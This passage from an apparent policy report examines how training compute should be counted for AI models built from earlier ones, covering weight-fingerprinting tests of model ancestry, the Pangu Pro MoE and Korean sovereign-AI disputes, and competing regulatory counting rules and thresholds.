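| SB 1047 | Covered separately | Not covered separately | Not covered separately |

The original RAISE Act gave the opposite result from the whole-lineage reading because it used the cost of the final training run. That run cost about $29 million for Further-trained and $18 million for Enlarged, well below the main definition's $100 million threshold. Distilled cost $5.9 million to train, which exceeded the $5 million threshold for distilled models. Distilled's developer would still have had no duties unless it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total.

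## Checking a developer's account of what its model was built from

Every total so far depends on the auditor knowing which earlier models the new one was built from. That information usually comes from the developer, who may leave out a parent model by mistake or on purpose. An auditor can check the developer's account against four kinds of evidence, starting with the easiest to obtain.

| Evidence | What an auditor can learn from it | What it can miss |
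|---|---|---|
| Declared parents and licences | Which model the developer says it used, and on what terms | Undeclared parents, exact checkpoints, teachers |
| Training logs and chip-hours | Fresh compute, and whether a run began from trained weights | Other companies' compute, runs missing from the records |
| Configuration and tokenizer | Shared design or code | Whether the models share weights |
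| Weights | Whether two models have a common origin | Teachers, the direction of descent, the amount of compute |

### Declarations, records and files

Public declarations are patchy. Hugging Face hosts nearly three million models, and their developers can choose whether to name a parent. Nobody verifies what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research by Horwitz and colleagues that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models. Even a truthful entry may omit the checkpoint the developer started from and any teachers it used. A licence or contract can confirm that the developer had permission to use a model, but it needn't mention compute.

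Training records are more useful for counting compute. A log of the loss can show whether a run began from trained weights. A model with random weights gives every token about the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens its loss starts near ln(100,000), or 11.5. If the first entry in the log is close to 2, the model had already learned a lot before the run began.

Chip-hour records can reveal that a model was built from an undisclosed earlier one. Suppose the developer of Enlarged claims to have trained all 140 billion parameters from scratch on 18 trillion tokens. That would take 1.51 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 10.6 million hours on H100 chips at 40% utilisation. If the records cover only 1.8 million chip-hours, either they are incomplete or the model started from existing weights. The gap of 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP overstates the compute Enlarged inherited by a factor of two, because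 the first 15 trillion tokens were used to train a model half the size.

These checks often combine records from several companies. Large developers log their compute use by project, and cloud companies give customers tools to track theirs. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that compute accounting has no generally accepted standard, and that even divisions of one company can keep inconsistent records.

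A model's configuration file gives its number of layers and other design choices, and its tokenizer file lists its vocabulary. If two models' files match, that is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that one was built from the other, because developers openly copy each other's designs. OpenLLaMA has the same dimensions as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently. A model can also differ from the one it was built from. SOLAR, for example, has more layers than its parent, Mistral-7B.

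### How weight comparison tests descent

Training normally starts from random weights, so two models trained independently have different patterns of weights. A model built from another keeps much of the original's pattern, even after long further training.

The simplest test is to list the weights of both models in the same order and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir compared Mistral-7B with a compressed copy of itself and got 0.998. The same copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model. This test requires two models of the same shape.

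Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use a coarser measure that also works for models of different sizes. For each layer, they calculate the standard deviation of the attention weights, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. These values form a curve from the first layer to the last, and the test is the correlation between two models' curves:

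r = corr(σ_A, σ_B)

where σ_A and σ_B are the lists of standard deviations for models A and B. Fine-tuning barely changes the curve. The curves for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and a version that NVIDIA fine-tuned were virtually identical, and an upcycled Qwen model stayed very similar to its dense parent.

Unrelated models can have similar curves too. The short curves 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4 have a correlation of 0.8 because both rise, and models with similar designs may share such a trend. Most pairs of models that Yoon and colleagues compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. To interpret a correlation, an auditor needs to know the usual range for unrelated models.

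Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, instead calculate how likely a match is to arise by chance. They start with the embeddings, the lists of n numbers that represent each token inside a model, and use only tokens that appear in both vocabularies. They find the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's, and then the one-to-one pairing of the n positions that fits this rotation best. A score c measures the fit and equals n for an exact copy. For unrelated models, the probability of a score this high is at most about

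p = n! × exp(−c² / 2)

The factor n! allows for all the pairings the test could have chosen. When n is 896, c must exceed about 102 before the formula gives a probability below 1. Zhang and Goldstein gave a small Qwen model of this width a new tokenizer and trained it on 12 billion tokens. Compared with the original, it had a c of 326, which gives a probability of about 10^-20,806. If the embeddings don't match, the auditor still has to compare the other layers before ruling out a link.

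Even a match this strong doesn't prove that a model has inherited compute. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Models matched if they had the same starting weights and didn't if they had different ones, regardless of the data they had learned from. Two developers who used the same random starting weights could therefore produce matching models without either using the other's training. The test also can't determine whether A came from B, B came from A, or both came from a third model.

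Comparing weights can show how a developer enlarged or merged models. Zhang and Goldstein compared individual layers and confirmed that SOLAR consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by its last 24. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated each parent's share in a merged model, and for one published merge their estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. An auditor shouldn't scale each parent's compute by its share, because a merged model inherits every parent's training run in full, even that of a parent with a weight of only 0.1.

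### Error rates and access

Zhang and Goldstein compared five tests on LeaFBench, a public collection of related and unrelated models. The last column shows the share of related pairs each test found when it was set to wrongly match 1% of unrelated pairs.

| Test | What it compares | Accuracy | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the models' gradients respond to small changes in input | 81.2% | 37.4% |
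| REEF | Internal values when both models read the same text | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Direction of the weights | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Curves of standard deviations | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Zhang and Goldstein | Alignment of embeddings and other weights | 100% | 100% |

The researchers' own method got the perfect score. LeaFBench also has no pruned or enlarged models, so these error rates don't cover some of the cases that matter most for counting compute. Zhang and Goldstein tested 25 further models, including pruned and upcycled ones, and found every known link. *SELF* (2025) also reports detecting pruned and merged descendants of known models.

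False matches are the more serious error, because they can lead to a false accusation. Bin Adil and Aamir found none in 107 comparisons of unrelated models, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be almost 3%. The risk grows when an auditor searches a whole database, such as Bin Adil and Aamir's, which contains 37 base models. If each comparison had a 1% chance of a false match, and the errors were independent, a model with no relatives in that database would have a 31% chance of matching at least one.

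*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that returns a set of a model's likely relatives and limits the rate of false attributions. In a test with two true relatives among 50 candidates, the sets averaged 2.1 models and had 96% coverage of the true relatives.

Weight tests require access to both models' weights, so anyone can run them when both models are open. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a roughly 15-gigabyte model and finishes in about two minutes on a laptop. To test a closed model, an auditor needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power to inspect it. The developer could supply the tool's 1.5-megabyte summary instead of the weights, but the auditor would have to confirm that the summary came from the model in use.

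Without the weights, an auditor can only compare outputs. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) notes that this is common, because a suspect model may be available only as an online service. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters this way. Between 90% and 95% of the matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models. The share of correct matches would be lower in a population where few models were related. *Stemma* (2026) cautions that output signals can shift with the prompt, how a company deploys the model, and later training.

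### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

On 4 July 2025, a group called HonestAGI posted online the paper in which Yoon and colleagues claimed that Huawei had made Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model, by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They reported correlations between the two models of 0.867 to 0.973 for the four types of attention weights, with an average of 0.927, and similar curves for the feed-forward weights. According to zhangxinyue (2025) on the news site TMTPost, the accusers also pointed to a 2024 Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code.

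Huawei's research lab denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab also said it had followed the relevant standards when it used other open-source code, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Reusing that code could explain the copyright notice but not the similarity between the weights.

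The correlation is strong evidence but not proof. It is far above the usual range, and the same method later did well on LeaFBench. But LeaFBench doesn't test upcycling, and HonestAGI compared only twelve models in its main analysis. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, so how unusual 0.927 is depends on whether those pairs were related. Pangu's tokenizer also differs from Qwen's. HonestAGI guessed that Huawei had given the unmatched tokens new random embeddings, but offered no evidence.

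The dispute ended without a public resolution. The analysis disappeared from GitHub, where HonestAGI had posted it, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could repeat the calculations. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu Pro MoE as a model of unclear origin.

If the claim is true, the inherited compute is modest. Training a dense model with 14 billion parameters takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP per trillion tokens. Even 20 trillion tokens would take only 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

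### What "from scratch" meant in South Korea

In South Korea, the dispute was over a definition. The government had chosen five teams to compete to build a national AI model, with state support for the winners. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, whose model had scored well, for failing to meet the project's independence requirement. The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule* reports that Naver had used weights from Alibaba's Qwen in its model's vision encoder, the part that turns images into numbers. Yoo, in *Sovereign AI and the limits of autonomy*, says the ministry also objected to an audio encoder.

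The ministry said that a developer could use open-source designs but had to reset the weights and train them itself. Naver replied that it had built the model's architecture in-house and could replace the encoder at any time. Other critics said that using such components is standard practice, and some asked whether officials would have objected to an American component.

After the decision, Naver said it was "not considering a reapplication or filing an objection," according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). By October the project was entering its third evaluation, and the government expected to choose two finalists in February, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. Reuse was common outside the project. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based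 on Chinese foundation models*, reports that 49.3% of the 1,845 models Korean developers published on Hugging Face from January to August were built on Chinese models.

A rule like the ministry's and a compute count assess different things. Suppose a developer uses a pretrained encoder with 600 million parameters, trained on the equivalent of 1 trillion tokens. The encoder adds 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/2,800 of the EU's threshold, but using it breaks the rule. Distilled would seem to comply, because its developer trained every weight, even though all its training text came from Base.

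### Why output links are harder to prove

A weight test can't detect the link between a teacher and a student that started with new weights. If the student started from a third model's weights, the test will find that model instead of the teacher. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its weight test still recognised models after "distillation-related modifications". This phrase presumably refers to students that kept some of the original model's weights.

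Similar outputs are weaker evidence than similar weights, though they can be persuasive when they show rare knowledge. Zhang and Goldstein describe how investigators linked Llama3-V to the MiniCPM family in 2024 by asking about ancient Chinese inscriptions that few models could read. But Zhang and Goldstein also cite Jiang and colleagues, who found that models with different origins often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. A model may also have learned from another model's text on the public web without its developer knowing.

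A teacher's provider has better evidence, because its servers can record which accounts sent prompts and how much text they received. If the provider accuses a company of distilling its model without permission, these logs may not show who controlled the accounts. They also can't show whether the company trained a model on the text, which model it trained, or how many times it used each answer. Proof of those points has to come from the company's own records.

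Even a proven case may involve little compute. If the logs show that a company obtained 20 billion tokens from Base, generating those tokens and training a 14-billion-parameter student on them once would together take about 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of the EU's threshold.

Outsiders usually don't know how many active parameters a closed teacher has, so even a precise token count gives them only a rough estimate of compute. They also can't tell from the amount of text how much the student gained.

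### When an ancestor's compute was never published

An auditor may identify a parent model and still find no figure for its compute. Casper and colleagues say that precise figures for open models are often impossible to find because developers document their models inconsistently. They suggest that regulators publish suitable estimation methods and acceptable margins of error.

Suppose Base's developer had published the weights but neither the compute nor the number of training tokens. The auditor can count the 70 billion parameters directly. If Base had experts, the configuration file would also give the number that process each token, which the auditor needs for the active parameters. The token count has to come from indirect evidence, such as comparable models released around the same time. If these suggest 10 to 20 trillion tokens, the total for Further-trained is

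```
                          Low             High
Inherited from Base   4.2 × 10^24     8.4 × 10^24   FLOP
Fresh                 4.2 × 10^24     4.2 × 10^24
Total                 8.4 × 10^24     1.26 × 10^25
```

The middle of the inherited range is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, with an error of 33% either way, slightly more than the 30% the European Commission accepts. But the fresh compute is known, so the error in the total is 20%.

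The range still includes 10^25, so the auditor should also report the token count at which the answer changes. Further-trained exceeds the threshold if Base trained on more than about 13.8 trillion tokens, so the auditor can ask Base's developer whether it did. A probability would depend heavily on assumptions. If every token count between 10 and 20 trillion is equally likely, the chance of exceeding the threshold is 62%. If equal proportional increases are equally likely, so that 10 to 14.1 trillion is as likely as 14.1 to 20 trillion, the chance is about 53%.

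Information about chips gives a separate check. If we know Base's developer used 4,096 H100 chips for 45 days, the usual utilisation of 20% to 60% gives 3.2 × 10^24 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This range agrees with the first estimate but is too wide to improve it. If the two ranges didn't overlap, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong. Test scores can't replace either method, because they are evidence only about adjusted compute.

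The estimate from parameters and tokens covers only pretraining. Base's developer may also have used compute for reinforcement learning or for generating synthetic data. The auditor should therefore describe the upper figure as an estimate for pretraining, not as a limit on Base's total compute.

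## Choosing a counting rule for models with ancestors

A counting rule has to settle which compute in a lineage belongs to a model, and which company has duties once the total passes a threshold. A regulator can compare the possible rules with five tests:

- Equal capability: models that can do the same things get the same result, however their developers made them.
- Checkability: an auditor can reproduce the count from records it can obtain.
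- Resistance to gaming: a developer can't lower the count by rearranging the work, for example by dividing it between two companies.
- Light burden: a company that makes a small change to a large model doesn't take on a frontier developer's duties.
- No double counting: each training run counts only once for a given model.

Most of these tests reflect the aims of two papers. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their proposals treat equally capable models alike, are practical for regulators and place little burden on small organisations. Casper and colleagues want standards that are hard to game and work the same way across companies and jurisdictions.

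| Rule | Equal capability | Checkable | Hard to game | Light burden | No double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh compute only | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh and inherited compute | Partly | With the parent's records | Mostly | Not by itself | If the auditor lists runs |
| A teacher's training as well | No | Rarely | Partly | No | If the auditor lists runs |
| Relative line (15% or one third) | Partly | With the parent's records | Only if successive changes add up | Yes | Yes |
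| Lower thresholds for reused models | Only if the assumed saving is right | Partly | No | No | Only if inherited compute stays out |

The tests often conflict. Counting more of a lineage usually treats equal models more alike, but the auditor then needs records from more companies.

### Fresh and inherited compute

If a rule counts only fresh compute, the developer or its cloud company has every figure in its records, and a startup that fine-tunes a large model stays far below any threshold. The own-compute reading of California's SB 53 comes close to this rule.

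The rule's weakness is that it can give different counts to models that took the same total compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens in a single run, while another trains Base on 10 trillion more tokens. Each model took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total, and the two could be almost equally capable. Under the rule, the first model counts as 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and the second as 4.2 × 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could exploit this by training a model to just below the threshold and then fine-tuning it on general data in a separate run.

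Fast-growing budgets could make inherited compute unimportant for the leading developers, but this defense of the rule doesn't cover companies that build on someone else's much larger model.

Counting inherited compute in full, as the EU does, removes the advantage of splitting a training run. Pistillo and Villalobos hesitate to recommend this for the United States because regulators could not track every small fine-tuning run.

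That is an objection to imposing duties on everyone who modifies a model. A small run almost never moves a model across a threshold. The burden arises when the original model already exceeds the threshold, because every fine-tuned copy then exceeds it too. A regulator can avoid this burden by limiting duties to companies that added a substantial amount of compute, while still counting the whole weight lineage.

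### A teacher's training

Casper and colleagues would count a teacher's training compute, because otherwise a developer could use most of its compute on the teacher and report only the student's. They say the European Commission's draft guidelines also supported counting it, although the final annex excludes it. Epoch AI likewise says a full account of distillation has to include the teacher's training. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an extreme case where a developer trains an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never releases it and sells only the student.

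But a teacher's training compute is a poor measure of how much the student gained. For the student that learned from Base's probabilities on 280 billion tokens, the total including Base's training was about 100 times the adjusted compute. An equally good student of a smaller teacher could have a far lower total.

A regulator could count only part of the teacher's training compute toward each student, for instance by dividing it equally among the students. But as with shared training text, each share would shrink with every new student, so a developer could reduce a student's count by training other students it had no use for.

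Counting the compute used to run the teacher, but not to train it, avoids this problem. The figure depends on how much text the teacher read or wrote for the student, which the company running the teacher can log. The rule omits the teacher's training compute even if the teacher is unreleased, but a regulator can apply the threshold to that teacher directly. As Pistillo and Villalobos point out, regulators would then have to look for unreleased models.

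### A line at 15% or one third

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning compute towards the US threshold only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". The European Commission's one-third cutoff instead helps decide whether someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The compute used for the modification counts towards the model's total either way.

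Ignoring contributions below a cutoff can reverse the ranking of two models by compute. Suppose the cutoff is between 14% and 16% of the original model's compute. If a developer fine-tunes a model of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP with another 14%, the true total is 1.08 × 10^26, but the rule ignores the fine-tuning and puts the model below a 10^26 threshold. A model of 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP fine-tuned with another 16% has a smaller true total, 1.01 × 10^26, but the rule counts the fine-tuning and puts the model above the threshold.

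Pistillo and Villalobos also make an arithmetic error. They write that with a 15% line, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within the US threshold. Adding 15% to such a model gives only about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. For a 15% increase to reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the original model must have used about 8.7 × 10^25. Since 1.5 × 10^25 is 15% of 10^26, they may have confused the size of the modification with the size of the original model.

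Their argument about burden still holds after the correction. They estimate that 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million and conclude that only large organisations could afford to exceed that threshold. The smallest modification that exceeds 15% and takes a model past 10^26 is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $13 million at that price. With the EU's threshold of 10^25, the same calculation gives $1.3 million, which many more companies could afford.

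Neither percentage marks the point where new abilities appear, so a relative threshold works better for deciding who has duties than for measuring how much compute a model took.

### Lower thresholds for reused models

For other kinds of reuse, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold in proportion to the compute that the technique saves:

| Technique | US threshold | EU threshold | Saving this implies |
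|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, kickstarting or reincarnation | 10^25 | 10^24 | 90% |
| Model expansion | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 50% |
| Model expansion, cautious version | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | 80% |

Separately, they suggest that the rules should cover any model made by distillation, kickstarting or reincarnation if its teacher exceeds the ordinary threshold, regardless of the new model's own compute.

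The idea follows from treating equally capable models alike. If a technique halves the compute needed for a given performance, half the usual compute should trigger the same duties. The figures are less well supported. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion saves 20% to 76% of compute, which corresponds to US thresholds of 8 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^25. The cautious figure of 2 × 10^25 is slightly lower than even their highest estimate supports. The 35% saving measured for stacking at 7 billion parameters would give 6.5 × 10^25. For distillation, the factor of 2.5 from their own language-model data would give 4 × 10^25 instead of 10^25.

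They also don't specify whether the lower threshold applies to fresh compute or to the total. For Enlarged, the fresh compute of 2.52 × 10^24 FLOP is below 5 × 10^24 and above 2 × 10^24, while the total of 8.82 × 10^24 is above both. Using the total would count the benefit of the old model twice, because the lower threshold already allows for it. Oddly, it would also mean that Base, which at 6.3 × 10^24 is below the EU's ordinary threshold, would exceed the lower one once someone doubled its size and trained it for a single step.

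Whether Distilled exceeds the proposed EU threshold of 10^24 FLOP also depends on the counting rule. Training the student took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but adding the compute Base used to write the text brings the total to 2.24 × 10^24.

Lower thresholds also give developers a reason to conceal how they made a model. A developer who admits to using a teacher would face a threshold ten times lower, and a weight test cannot detect distillation into new weights. Expansion is easier to detect because the larger model keeps recognisable copies of the old layers.

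Automatic coverage has no minimum size. In the earlier example, generating a million short answers with a teacher of Base's size and training the student on them took 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $110 of compute at $100 million per 10^26 FLOP. If the teacher had exceeded the threshold, this would be enough to bring an otherwise small model under the rules. New York's original RAISE Act avoided such cases by covering a student only if it cost more than $5 million.

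Pistillo and Villalobos expected few developers to be affected. At the end of 2024, they counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 with models above 10^24. They concede that the number could grow because the techniques are cheap, and note that a team of six made Orca. The largest training runs have since grown considerably, so these counts are out of date.

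They also propose converting unusually high compute during use into an equivalent amount of training compute. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10^15 FLOP per request instead of 10^11, and they treat this as equivalent to training with 10^26 FLOP, a hundredfold increase. They call the increase per request three orders of magnitude, but it is four. They also say the benefit levels off after two or three orders of magnitude on most tasks.

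### Two accounting standards

Casper and colleagues don't set thresholds. Their seven principles describe how developers should produce the figures that a regulator compares with them:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs a developer incurs on the way to the final system, including data preparation and teachers.
2. Leave out what went into existing, openly available resources.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
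4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require itemised reports that others can audit.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one triggering duties.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

The exemption for open resources has the largest effect on models with ancestors. If Base's weights were open, another company that made Further-trained would count only its own 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Casper and colleagues argue for the exemption on the grounds that records for open models are often inconsistent and that anyone can already use such a model without effort. But Further-trained may be more capable than the open model. And although the exemption makes counts easier to check, it gives Further-trained a lower count than it would have if one company had trained it from start to finish.

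They would limit it for a developer's own recent releases, such as those from the six months before work on the new model began. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model, continue training it and leave out all the compute used before publication. A developer could still get round the limit by waiting six months, but competitors would have the weights in the meantime, and at fivefold annual growth the compute of leading models would more than double.

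The principles also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so they can't divide a project by passing an open checkpoint between them. This could matter for Composer 2, since Moonshot described Cursor's access to Kimi K2.5 as an authorised commercial partnership. Kimi's compute would count if the two companies had developed Composer 2 together, but would be exempt if the arrangement was only a licence. For closed models, the principles cover what a developer buys, but don't specify whether buying access to a model means counting its training compute or only the compute used for the requests.

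The itemised report would list every activity in data preparation, training and testing, with its purpose, the calculation behind its compute and cost, and the reasons for any estimate or exemption. An auditor could use it to recalculate a total under a different rule, or to check whether training that a developer presents as only reducing risk also improves capabilities. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reports add to the regulatory burden and could expose sensitive information.

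The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which an association of large AI companies published in 2024, sets out a narrower method:

| Item | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher's training | Counts, unless the teacher is an exempt open model | Not mentioned |
| Discarded versions and branches | Count | Don't count |
| Recomputation to save memory | Counts | Doesn't count |
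| Separately trained models in one product | Count as one system | Count separately |
| Permitted inaccuracy | Reasonable estimates, with reasons | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% |
| Several versions of one base model | Left open | Only the best needs reporting, for example every six months |

Casper and colleagues object that the narrower method lets developers leave out large parts of their work, above all a teacher's training. They are also right to worry about discarded branches, because choosing among finished models can improve the result, just as choosing among generated answers can. If the developer of Further-trained ran its 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training three different ways and kept the best model, it would have used 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, but the Forum's method would count only a third of that.

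For recomputation, the Forum's method is better, because counting it could raise a model's total by a third without any difference in capability.

The 5% tolerance could change the result for Further-trained. Its total exceeds the EU's threshold by 5%, so approximations that removed 4.9% would put it just below the threshold, at 9.99 × 10^24. A tolerance should therefore not apply to models this close to a threshold.

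If a developer combines separately trained models and then trains the combination further, the Forum counts the result as one model and includes all their compute. It doesn't discuss a plain average of weights. The merger of Coder and Solver needs no further training, so it's unclear how this method would count it.

### Two companies that each add 30%

Suppose one company trains Base further with 30% of Base's compute, and a second company then adds 30% to the result:

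```
Base                                       6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
First company     0.3 × 6.3 × 10^24    =   1.89 × 10^24
Second company    0.3 × 8.19 × 10^24   =   2.46 × 10^24
Total                                      1.06 × 10^25
```

No single company has used 10^25 FLOP, so a rule that counts only fresh compute leaves the model below that threshold. Counting inherited compute puts the model above it, but someone still has to be responsible for the model. If the one-third test compares each company's run with the model it started from, neither company becomes a provider. If it compares each run with Base, the second company's share is 39%, so that company becomes a provider.

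Under the 15% line, both additions count, so the total exceeds the threshold. Even if each company stayed just below 15%, a regulator could use the phrase "in the aggregate" to add their runs together. But Pistillo and Villalobos don't say who would then have the duties. Giving them to whoever takes the combined additions past 15% would be harsh, because that company might have made only a trivial change after someone else had added 14.9%.

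A regulator could instead place the duties on the company whose run takes the lineage total past the threshold, provided that run exceeds a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 10^24 FLOP, or about $1 million at the price used above, the second company would be responsible, and ordinary fine-tuning would stay exempt. Companies could still avoid the rule with a chain of smaller runs, but they would need at least four to bring Base's total above 10^25 FLOP. Companies acting under a formal agreement would count as one.

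The rule works only if the second company knows about every earlier run, so each company in the chain would have to pass on a list of training runs along with the weights.

### Open weights with unknown compute

A rule based on fresh compute works even if nobody has published the open model's compute, and so does the exemption that Casper and colleagues propose. Any rule that uses inherited compute or a relative threshold needs an estimate of that figure, and a high estimate isn't always the cautious choice.

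Suppose Base is the open model, its compute is somewhere between 4.2 × 10^24 and 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a company trains it further with 2 × 10^24:

| Estimate for Base | Company's share of Base's compute | One-third test | Total | EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 × 10^24 | 48% | Provider | 6.2 × 10^24 | Below |
| 8.4 × 10^24 | 24% | Not a provider | 1.04 × 10^25 | Above |

A higher estimate of the parent's compute raises the total but lowers the modifier's relative share. With the low estimate, the company is responsible for a model below the threshold, but with the high estimate, the model is above the threshold and nobody is responsible for it under the test.

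A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing one compute estimate for each widely used open model. Every modifier would start from the same estimate, and the original developer could correct it by supplying records. The estimate would still need an error range. A fixed minimum for the modifier's own run would prevent a high estimate from leaving nobody responsible.

### Measuring changes in behaviour

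Another approach is to test how much a modification changed what the model does. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the capability profiles of the original and modified models. Their study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, was written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

*A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* describes how to build such a profile. Evaluators score a model in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The distance between the two profiles is

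d = Σ_i |C_original,i − C_modified,i|

where C is a model's score in area i.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum because it can add up successive changes. Suppose one company raises a model's reasoning score by one point, and another then raises its comprehension score by one point. The distance from the original is now 2, whereas a measure based on the largest single change would still give 1. Changes add up this way as long as they affect different areas or move the same area in the same direction. The regulator also has to compare each new model with the original, not just with the previous version.

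This approach treats all techniques alike and needs no record of anyone's compute, so it would work for open weights whose training compute is unknown. But a developer can measure the change only after making it, whereas it can estimate compute, and so give notice, before training. The sum also counts losses the same way as gains, so a model that became much worse at reasoning would count as new, although that is no reason for closer oversight.

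Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider comparing answers to individual questions. Two models can have the same capability profile and still answer many questions differently. The measure they describe corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If observed agreement is 0.7 and expected agreement is 0.4, κ is 0.5. A value of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as independent models would. The method works best on multiple-choice questions, which can miss the gains from reasoning distillation. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because general-purpose models have to handle a wide range of tasks.

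They also examine whether compute could stand in for behavioural tests. The compute needed to make the same change varies widely between fine-tuning methods, and adding a skill is much harder than removing one. They therefore recommend experiments on each common method before a regulator relies on compute as a proxy. They propose no threshold for compute or behaviour, and admit that testing every modified model could be moderately burdensome. The European Commission (2025) says the wider project behind the study informed its guidelines, which use compute for the indicative test.

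### Triggers based on capability

A regulator could also assess only how capable the finished model is, ignoring both its ancestry and how much it was changed. The Frontier Model Forum says thresholds based more directly on capabilities would be preferable, and treats compute as a stopgap until capability measures mature.

California nearly adopted a rule that was in effect based on adjusted compute. As Pistillo and Villalobos recount, a May 2024 draft of Senate Bill 1047 covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The rule would have applied equally to distilled, enlarged and further-trained models. Legislators dropped the clause from the final bill. At the end of 2024, no known model exceeded 10^26 operations, so there was no reference model for the comparison.

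*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises a more basic objection to using the discovery of dangerous capabilities as the trigger for regulation. Developers would then have a reason not to look for them. Researchers also disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and some may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. The paper argues that a main purpose of regulation is to resolve such questions, so whether regulation applies shouldn't depend on having already answered them.

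This objection is weaker when compute or another measure has already triggered a duty to test, because a developer can't avoid that duty by not testing. Capability results can then determine which further duties apply, including for a reused model whose compute is a poor predictor of its abilities.

### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They mention other versions, such as a test based on compute spending alone or one that combines spending with a compute threshold for models. Epoch AI also suggests regulating organisations to avoid disputes over what counts as training compute.

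Much of their case rests on how hard compute is to count. They ask whether a developer should count a failed experiment, or count the same steps twice after restarting a run from an earlier checkpoint. If a model keeps learning while people use it, training compute might include everything it does. They also describe another form of ancestry, in which a model above the threshold discovers a better design and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. The new model would use neither the first model's weights nor its outputs, so no lineage rule discussed so far would connect the two.

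With a company-level trigger, regulators don't have to decide where one model ends and another begins. A company could report regularly on major new capabilities in any of its systems, whether it built them by training from scratch, merging models or distilling one. Regulators could also oversee practices that a compute count doesn't measure, such as how a company keeps its training methods secret.

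Companies might split their spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, such as tests of common control in banking law. They also expect so few companies at the frontier that a split would be obvious.

The more serious objection is that the rule would miss capable models from smaller companies, which reuse makes more likely. In the earlier example, a company could reach an adjusted compute of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP by adding only 10^24 to a strong open model. At $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the new run would cost about $1 million, a thousandth of the proposed trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-level rules may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They still think the leading companies would need separate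 oversight, because the most advanced systems pose distinct risks.

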